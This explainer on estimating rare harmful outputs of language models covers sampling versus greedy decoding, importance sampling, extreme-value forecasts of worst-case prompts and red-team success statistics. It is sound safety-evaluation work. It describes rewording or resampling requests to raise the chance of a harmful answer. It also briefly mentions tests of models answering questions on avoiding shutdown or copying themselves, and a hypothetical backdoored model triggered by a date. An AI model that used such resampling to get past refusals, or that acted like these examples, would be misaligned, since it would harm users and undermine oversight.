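On a benchmark about invented authors, Scholten and colleagues found that the score from greedy decoding matched the mean over many samples for two unlearning methods. But that score didn't show how widely the samples varied, which matters when one leaked password is enough to cause harm. On harmful requests, however, the sampled answers of three small models were more toxic on average than their greedy answers.

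In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals of the information the model was meant to forget. Leak@k is the expected highest score among k sampled answers. If the score is yes or no, this equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for each question, averaged over the questions, where p is the probability that a single answer leaks. To estimate it, they draw 200 answers and calculate the share of all groups of k answers that contain a leak. If two of the 200 answers leak, 54% of the groups of 64 contain a leak.

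These are some of their results for a small Llama model and the benchmark about invented authors, at temperature 1 with no top-p cut:

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| After NPO, a widely used unlearning method | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the information | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| After RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

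Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from such results that nearly all existing methods fail to make models forget. The retrained model's score weakens that conclusion because it also rises, to 0.622, even though this model never saw the information. A model can guess some answers, such as an author's main subject, and 128 attempts allow many guesses. Most of the rise after NPO would probably have occurred even if the model had forgotten everything. The gap between NPO and the retrained model is better evidence of remaining memory, and it grows from 0.037 with one sample to 0.123 with 128.

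RULE repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any answers that leak the information to the material the model must forget. The trained model scores far below one that never had the information, which suggests that it has learned to avoid the right answers rather than forget them. A developer may want this for dangerous instructions.

### The usual answer and the rare one

Larsen's results look much less alarming than those of Angell and colleagues because they measure how often a single answer differs from a model's most common type of response to the same prompt. Larsen drew 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance, and Larsen treated the most common label as correct. By that standard, a single answer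 from Llama 3.1 8B gives the wrong label for 7.5% of prompts. When Larsen compared it with only the five answers at the same temperature, the error was 1.3% with greedy decoding and 9.7% at temperature 1.

A prompt that produces a harmful answer in one of five samples counts as refused under this standard, so a test that misses the harmful answer counts as correct. The 1.3% figure also comes from comparing greedy answers with other greedy answers, so it doesn't measure how well a greedy test predicts sampled behaviour. The two studies suggest that one test predicts a model's usual answer fairly well but its rare answers very poorly.

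Some of the variation Larsen found depends on how harm is defined. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. The average across models was 24.9%, but fell to 11.4% when partial help counted as a refusal. For Llama, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

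Larsen also estimates that someone who keeps repeating a prompt would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance. This figure covers only prompts that produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers, so no prompt in the group could need more than 20 attempts on average. It leaves out prompts with rates such as 1 in 10,000.

### Two levels of variation

The harm a model does in use depends on which prompts it receives and on each prompt's elicitation probability. According to Angell and colleagues, most existing tests search through many prompts but draw only one or a few answers from each. Models that behave very differently can have the same average over those answers. The table compares two invented models, each tested on 1,000 prompts.

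| | Every prompt has a rate of 0.001 | One prompt has a rate of 1 and the others 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One sample from every prompt | 63% chance of at least one harmful answer | Exactly one harmful answer |
| 1,000 samples from one randomly chosen prompt | 63% chance of at least one harmful answer | 0.1% chance of any harmful answer |
| Greedy decoding | Probably no harmful answers | The same prompt still fails every time |

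If a single prompt causes all the harm, an investigator can look for what sets it apart, and a filter or extra training on similar prompts may solve the problem. If every prompt instead produces harmful answers at a rate of 0.001, no feature of one prompt explains the harm, and the investigator has to explain why the model gives harmful answers a small probability on all of them. The developer then has to lower that probability across all prompts or check answers before users see them.

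Drawing one sample per prompt is nevertheless the best way to estimate the average rate. Let Q be the rate for a prompt, and suppose a tester picks N prompts at random and draws m samples from each:

variance of the estimated average = [Var(Q) + (average of Q(1 − Q)) / m] / N

For a fixed total number of samples, N × m, the variance is smallest when m is 1, because a new prompt adds more information about the average than another sample from an old one. But taking one sample per prompt can't distinguish the two models in the table, since a sample from a randomly chosen prompt has a 0.001 chance of being harmful for either model. Taking two samples per prompt can distinguish them, because the chance that both are harmful is one in a million for the first model and one in 1,000 for the second.

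Real models fall between these extremes, and small changes in wording can move a request a long way between them. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the tested model and correcting for the difference. The rewordings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. These are the estimates for one request:

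| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00020 | 0.45 |

Choosing the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, because some will be too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore also sampled answers in the ordinary way for the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts. They found that the rewordings generally meant the same thing, though a slightly stronger verb might account for part of a change.

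For this request, sampling Phi-4 10,000 times with the original wording would have less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. Sampling it ten times with each of the 25 rewordings, 250 samples in total, would have at least an 88% chance.

### Greedy decoding as a safeguard

If rare harmful answers come from the random draw, a developer could remove the draw by deploying the model with greedy decoding. In the permission example, this lowers the probability of a bypass from 0.01 to zero. It would also stop users from getting a harmful answer just by repeating a request. With Llama-3.1-8B in the test by Angell and colleagues, users who repeated a request would get a harmful answer for 1.6% of requests instead of 74.0%.

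The evidence that greedy tests miss rare harm shows that testers shouldn't use greedy decoding on a model that developers will deploy with sampling. It isn't an argument against this proposal, because harmful answers that appear only in samples can't reach users who only ever receive greedy answers. But anyone can sample from an open-weight model, so its developer can't rely on this protection.

Greedy decoding also has the serious drawback that when its answer to a prompt is harmful, every user who sends that prompt receives it. If 60% of samples would have been harmful, the rate may rise to 100%. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that an attack which works once against a deterministic model will work reliably afterwards. Attackers who can't get a new random draw can still try new wordings. Ordinary users vary their wording too, and an agent's prompt changes with what its tools return,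 so its behaviour can still differ between runs.

Greedy decoding is also less predictable on a real server than in theory. Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature zero, and all five answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Across the four models, the safety label changed for 5–12% of prompts. Some of these changes came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical answers for nine of the 81 Qwen prompts whose label changed. Thinking Machines Lab's routines can remove the numerical variation, but they run more slowly.

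The best argument for deterministic operation is that it simplifies testing. If the server really does return the same answer to a prompt every time, one test shows what that answer is, and a tester can use the remaining tests on other prompts. After an incident, an investigator can reproduce the answer exactly. After an update, the developer can check whether any answer to a fixed set of prompts has changed.

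But greedy decoding makes answers less varied, rules out voting among samples and, according to Google, may weaken reasoning in Gemini 3 models. Joshi and colleagues propose a weaker goal, distributional reproducibility, which means that the rates of different outcomes should stay the same across seeds, hardware and server loads, even if individual answers differ. This is usually enough for safety tests, because a rate measured before release then holds for the same prompts afterwards. Sampled answers are also repeatable with Thinking Machines Lab's routines and a recorded seed, so reproducing an incident doesn't require greedy decoding.

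*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy decoding only for refusals. The program first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of phrases that usually open a refusal. If the text continues to match, it completes the greedy refusal and returns it. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples an answer as usual.

They tested this on seven open-weight models and 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2.0, well above normal settings, 14.5–38.2% of the prompts a model refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. With the gate, this fell to 1.5–11.9%. The gate added 2–4% to the typical response time for prompts the model didn't refuse. A non-refusal isn't always harmful, since about half the test prompts were ones a model should answer.

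The remaining failures came from refusals that didn't match any phrase on the list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the program missed about 20% of greedy refusals, although most of the sampled answers to those prompts were also refusals. The gate adds no protection when the greedy answer is already harmful. It also leaves a small risk when the greedy answer is harmless, because between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples for those prompts at temperature 2.0 were harmful, depending on the model.

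## Estimating probabilities too small to count

A developer can't sample a million answers to every prompt, so they have to estimate some risks without enough harmful answers to count. They may want to know the probability that a particular prompt produces a harmful answer, even though no test has produced one. They may also want to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send after deployment. Both estimates require assumptions that counting doesn't.

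### Drawing from an altered model

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a tiny probability for one prompt. The tester draws answers from a different model, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the original model's probability of completion y, and q(y) the altered model's. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then:

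P(harmful) = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over draws from the altered model. With k draws, the estimate is:

estimate = [w(y₁)h(y₁) + … + w(yₖ)h(yₖ)] / k, where w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. The tester can calculate this fraction for each answer because both models compute the probability of every token. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

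Suppose the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 and the tester samples 500 answers. With k samples and true probability p, the relative standard error of plain counting is √((1 − p)/(kp)), which here is √(0.9999/0.05), or about 447%. About 95% of such tests contain no harmful answers, so the estimate is zero. In the rest, the estimate is at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times the true probability.

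Now suppose an altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of the 500 draws are harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Its relative standard error is √(0.8/100), or about 9%. Plain counting would need 1.25 million draws to be as precise.

Real weights vary, and an altered model may rarely go wrong in some of the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are plain instructions and half are stories that contain the instructions. The altered model gives plain instructions in 19.9% of draws and stories in 0.1%. Each plain answer then has a weight of about 0.00025, and each story has a weight of 0.05. In 61% of tests with 500 draws, no story appears and the estimate is around half the true value. All the harmful answers in those tests have the same small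 weight, so the tester can't tell from the results that the estimate is too low.

| 500 draws from | Harmful answers on average | Relative standard error | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.05 | 447% | Zero |
| An ideal altered model | 100 | 9% | Close to the true value |
| An altered model that neglects stories | 100 | 71% | About half the true value |

Long answers make the weights less stable. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that modest mismatches at each token can build up into extreme weights. If two 500-token answers have ratios of 0.99 and 0.98 at every token, the first has about 160 times the weight of the second.

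### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for their estimates on reworded requests. They sampled from an altered version of each model, with settings that control how far it departs from the original. A larger departure makes harmful answers more common but the importance weights more uneven. They used 10% of the requests to choose the settings for each model, and this choice gave a lower error than the others they tried.

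For most of the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 draws agreed well with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested it on flattery and invented facts, with 20 harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer behaviour. The reduction in samples is far smaller than the 2,500-fold reduction in the ideal example, partly because many requests had higher rates, which counting can estimate with fewer samples, and partly because real weights are uneven.

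The comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out. If it stays in, its ordinary count is about 58% too high on average, because counts of zero have been removed. For much rarer answers, the ordinary samples provide almost nothing to compare with. The estimate of about one in a million for Phi-4's response to one request therefore depends entirely on the altered model having covered the ways Phi-4 could answer it.

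This estimator did worse in an outside test. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 draws. The average of five runs was off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. The average of five plain counts of the same size would typically be off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%.

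The reason may be that their altered model hardly made harmful answers more common. Harmful answers made up 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of its draws, compared with 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% of the original model's. The test shows that importance sampling can do worse than counting when the altered model is a poor choice, but it isn't strong evidence against the versions that Angell and colleagues tuned. A tester should check that harmful answers are much more common in the altered model before trusting the weights.

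### Finding rare answers without an altered model

Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies texts in the rare, higher-risk groups and drops some from the crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

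Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look like refusals and two look like the start of harmful help, each with a weight of 0.01. The program continues 50 copies from each group. Each copy in the refusal group now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each copy in the other group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If a copy in the second group becomes a harmful answer, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate, so the program can detect probabilities well below 1 in 100 with only 100 answers. Early on, the program sorts answers by the model's internal activity, because a few words are rarely enough to predict how an answer will end, and later it sorts them by the judge's score.

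The estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the texts, but poor sorting makes it unreliable. In a test on a small model that writes stories, where about 1 in 80,000 stories was toxic, the best versions needed about half as many samples as counting. For harmful requests to Llama, where the rates were much higher, the errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, about the same as counting would give.

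The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused their existing samples. This change raised the true probability from about 0.00004 to 0.0003. The error of the estimator from Angell and colleagues rose from 3% to 58%, because its altered model was tuned to produce the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted. The versions of the new method that used internal activity had errors of 1–2% under the wider definition.

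Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare answers by changing a completion in many small steps. The program cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance rule favours texts with a higher score for the rare property, so the completions gradually drift towards it. After enough steps, each text y appears with a probability proportional to:

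p(y) × exp(−λφ(y))

Here φ(y) is the score and λ sets the strength of the push, with negative values favouring high scores. The researchers know λ, so they can correct for the push afterwards and combine samples drawn at several strengths. The original model's probabilities cancel out of the correction, so the basic method needs only completions, not the model's weights, though the service providing them must let the model continue a text from the middle.

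They tested it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story rated very hard to read by a formula based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million tokens each, their method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with 4.2 million samples. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of the smallest estimates by almost 100%, so those figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

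The method also helps explain the rare texts by producing many examples of them. Many of the stories that were hardest to read repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave the repetition a high probability once it had begun. But readability is a convenient test case because the score changes gradually. If nearly every answer scores zero for harm, the program can't use the scores to find changes that lead towards a harmful one. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need a smoother substitute score.

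A cheaper approach estimates the rate in models where the behaviour is common and extends the trend. In a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the logits of a model with those of a less safe version:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

Setting α = 1 gives the original model. In experiments, once the harmful rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line predicts a rate of 1 in 100,000 at α = 1.

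Small errors in the measured rates grow along the line. With 100 answers at each setting, a rate of 1% means one harmful answer. If chance produced two instead, the line through these two points would predict a rate 16 times as high. Pernice and Aranguri fit the line to more points than this, which reduces the problem, but the lowest nonzero rate that 100 answers can show is still 1%. To predict a rate of 1 in 100,000, the line must extend across three orders of magnitude without data, and there is no theoretical guarantee that it stays straight.

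Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts to which a small Qwen model gave no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and tried to separate those that would produce one within 100,000 attempts from those that wouldn't. Their method matched the AUROC of plain counting with up to 30 times fewer answers, which is the "30×" in the title. This result is useful for deciding which prompts to examine further. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the predicted rates. The method also beat importance sampling, but they drew those samples from the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

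### When the judge makes more errors than the model

None of these methods corrects the judge's errors. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.01%, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless answers. Among a million ordinary samples, it correctly flags about 100 and wrongly flags about 1,000. About 91% of its flags are then false, and the estimated rate is about 11 times the true rate.

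With importance sampling, this error is large in some tests and absent from others. In the ideal example with 500 draws, about 400 are harmless. The original model gives harmless answers slightly more often than the altered one, so each has a weight of about 1/0.8 = 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for a harmful answer. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer as harmful therefore adds 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true probability. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one test in three contains at least one such mistake. The estimates from the other tests are nearly right, so two testers using the same judge and model could report rates that differ by a factor of 26.

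False flags are easier to correct here than with counting, though. Checking a million ordinary samples means reading about 1,100 flagged answers to find the 100 harmful ones. The importance-sampling test produces only about 100 flags, and a false one stands out because its weight is enormous. Reading the flagged answers with the largest weights first should catch the errors that matter most. A large weight doesn't prove an error, because the neglected stories in the earlier example also have large weights.

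Missing harmful answers usually has a smaller effect. A judge that overlooks half of them, regardless of their weight, halves the estimate. The effect is worse if the judge overlooks a type of harmful answer that is common in the original model and rare in the altered one, because the tester then loses the few examples that would have revealed that type.

### From one prompt to many

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting behaviour on others. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often randomly chosen prompts would make a small model choose a particular token under greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the choice of prompt. Importance sampling, which here means searching for prompts that produce the token, worked better than extrapolating from the model's logits, and both did better than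 random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same problem at probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, a search often finds no suitable prompt, so it estimates the probability as zero. Their method divides the event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. Six stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in a million.

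They also found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally, the new method beat the strongest older one in two of three small models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A team screening for catastrophic behaviour may reasonably prefer that bias, as long as false alarms don't take too much time away from real problems.

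Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine both kinds of randomness. They start from the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test and forecast three quantities for a larger set of n prompts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each prompt once:

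aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These measures can rank two systems differently. The table compares two invented sets of 10,000 prompts.

| | One prompt at 0.3, the others at 0.00001 | Every prompt at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| Behaviour frequency above 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 37% | 63% |

A developer looking for successful attacks would worry more about the first system, but the second is more likely to give at least one harmful answer, even though none of its prompts is particularly dangerous.

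### A straight line through the ten highest scores

To forecast these quantities, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.22 for a probability of 0.0001 and 0.37 for a probability of 0.5. It rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One is the Gumbel distribution, which also provides the noise for replaying a language model's draws. If the highest scores behave this way, the share of prompts with a score above s satisfies, for large s:

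ln(share above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative. The highest score among n prompts should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds, so setting the share to 1/n gives:

highest score ≈ −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test with 1,000 prompts is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.0001. Then one prompt in 1,000 reaches 0.001 and one in 100 reaches at least 0.0001. A line through just these two points gives the following forecasts.

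| Prompts | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 |

The score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 0.06 instead of 0.02. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

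### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk for 10,000 or more. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. The table gives the average error as a power of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

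| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line is better on all three, but an average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. According to Jones and colleagues, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If that percentage and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have a geometric average error of a factor of 3,000 or more. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, gives a better figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

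The line also underestimated the worst-query risk less often than the log-normal baseline did, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. The baseline probably does worse because it uses ordinary prompts to predict the most dangerous ones. Even a moderate underestimate of the highest scores can make the forecast frequency of dangerous prompts thousands of times too low.

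In another test, the prompts gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a role, such as a sales or medical assistant, and the model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, on questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. For a score combining the answers to ten questions, the baseline was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.06 against 0.07.

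The forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a cheap model that writes many attack prompts or an expensive one that writes fewer would find the most dangerous prompt. The predictions were correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. They were correct in 79% of cases where the choice made more than a 100-fold difference.

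### What the forecasts assume

Most of the chemical and biological tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of all harmful answers, because this takes only a single forward pass. But a prompt that asks for a numbered list may make harmful instructions likely and the fixed sentence almost impossible. Ranking prompts by this probability can therefore put the wrong ones in the top ten.

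Jones and colleagues checked this with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled up to 500 answers to each prompt and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, much smaller than with the fixed sentences. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only 10,000 prompts per substance, and an answer can contain the keyword without being useful.

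Importance sampling could replace the fixed sentence with an estimate for all harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues tried this with their 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated the risk of each, put 30% in a test set and used it to predict the highest risk among the rest. They didn't fit a line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

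P(highest risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one test prompt in 1,000 has a risk above τ, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 new prompts does. The predictions matched the results on the remaining prompts well at several thresholds.

This was an easier test than forecasting the risk of new requests. Angell and colleagues randomly split rewordings of only 309 requests, so almost every request had some versions in the test set and others among the prompts to predict. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split would be a better check. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any risk higher than the highest in the test set, which is why Jones and colleagues need a line to extrapolate beyond it.

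A line is reliable only if the test includes the kind of prompt that will turn out to be worst. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model give a harmful answer every time. A test with 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including the phrase. Without it, the line might forecast a worst-query risk of 0.02 for 100,000 prompts, as in the earlier table, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of those prompts contains the phrase and has a risk of 1. The ten highest scores can't reveal a cause of harm that no test prompt triggers. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of test prompts, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use is a millionfold increase.

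The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users. But attackers change their prompts when they find something that works, and users give models new tasks as the models improve. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Signs of that date would be extremely rare in prompts from 2026, so a forecast based on those prompts could correctly give a tiny risk, even though nearly every prompt in 2032 could trigger the abnormal behaviour.

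## Red-teaming a model whose answers vary

A forecast misses any danger that no test prompt triggers, so developers also red-team the model, which means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions under which it behaves harmfully. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour. When a model's answers vary, this rate depends partly on how many times the team tried each prompt, and the team may miss harmful behaviour by chance.

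### What a result establishes

Suppose a red team gets the agent from the permission example to bypass a restriction once. Like a bypass found in a log, this proves that the agent can bypass the restriction but not how often it does, especially if the team kept changing the prompt until something went wrong. If the team sees no bypass in n runs, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, but only for the prompts it used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines which gaps in such evidence more data can close. More runs without a bypass lower the limit for the tested prompts but leave the rate for untested prompts as uncertain as before.

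Developers usually respond to a harmful completion by changing the model or its instructions and trying the same prompt again. A harmless answer on the second try is very weak evidence that the change worked. If the prompt originally produced harmful completions 1% of the time, 100 runs in a row would all be harmless 37% of the time even with no change to the model.

A red team can single out a prompt because of one unlucky run. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts once each, every prompt has a 0.001 chance of producing a bypass, and one run does. That prompt is no more dangerous than the other 999. If the developer retrains the model and then sees 100 harmless runs of that prompt, the retraining will seem to have worked, although the old model would also have given 100 harmless runs 90% of the time. The developer should therefore use new runs to measure the prompt's bypass rate before retraining.

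Even a real repair may cover only one wording. Suppose 20 equally common wordings of a task each have a bypass rate of 0.03, and training removes the problem for the one the red team found. That wording then passes every test, but the average bypass rate falls only from 0.03 to 0.0285. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits Broomfield and colleagues with identifying the general problem that safety often fails to carry over between prompts with the same meaning but different structures.

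To show that the distribution moved, a developer has to compare rates before and after the repair on prompts that neither the red team nor the training used. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer needs about 770 runs before the repair and 770 after it. The comparison should include every branch, because probability removed from one branch has to go to others. An agent that no longer overrides the restriction may ask for permission more often, or it may start taking the files from an old backup.

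### Success within k attempts

Users and attackers can repeat a request, so some red teams count a prompt as a success if any of k attempts produces the behaviour. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i and the attempts are independent, then:

success within k = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Leak@k, the measure of how much a model reveals after unlearning, has this form when its scores are yes or no.

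Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how much a test can miss if it doesn't sample a model's answers repeatedly. They tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and found that a single greedy answer makes models look more robust than they are. Because more attempts can only raise the attack success rate, they compared tests that used equal amounts of computation. Repeated sampling still raised the rate by up to 37 percentage points, and it could change which model looked safer.

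You can't convert a success rate within k attempts into a rate for a different k unless you know how the risk varies between prompts. Suppose one company reports 20% success within ten attempts for model X, and another reports 5% in a single attempt for model Y, on the same prompts and with the same judge. If every prompt has the same rate for Y, ten attempts would succeed on about 40% of prompts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If 5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, ten attempts would still succeed on only 5%. Y's ten-attempt rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 40%, and similar reasoning gives a range for X's single-attempt rate.

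| | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | Between 2.2% and 20% | 20% (measured) |
| Model Y | 5% (measured) | Between 5% and 40% |

Either model could be the safer one at either number of attempts. To show which is safer, the companies would have to report results at the same values of k, and preferably at several, which would also show how the risk is spread across prompts. A curve that rises steeply from 1 to 100 attempts means that many prompts carry a small risk, while a flat curve means that a few prompts carry nearly all the risk.

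Ten runs per prompt give little information about whether an attack would succeed within 100 attempts. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of giving ten harmless answers in a row, yet it would almost certainly produce a harmful one within 100 attempts. The judge's false alarms also accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then after 100 attempts per prompt it will have recorded a false success on 9.5% of the prompts that never produce a harmful answer.

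"Attempt" also needs a definition. It can mean resending the identical prompt, rewording it, or continuing a conversation after a refusal. The formula covers only resending the identical prompt. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, in which case the attempts aren't independent.

### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams use these rates to rank models and to decide whether a new version is safer than the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) used measurement theory to work out when such comparisons are meaningful, and concluded in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the conditions are rarely met.

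Two attack success rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight ways of judging harm to identical model outputs. Many of the papers had taken their criteria from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating what the criteria were. The choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust.

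An invented example shows how changing the cutoff can reverse a ranking. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helps the attacker. Model A's answers score 0.6 on 10% of prompts and 0.9 on 2%. Model B's answers score 0.6 on 4% of prompts and 0.9 on 5%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the attack success rate is 12% for A and 9% for B. With a cutoff of 0.75, it is 2% for A and 5% for B. A single rate doesn't show that B gives the attacker a lot of help more often than A does, even though it helps less often overall. *What Counts as Attack Success?* tested only two open-weight models on one set of English prompts, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

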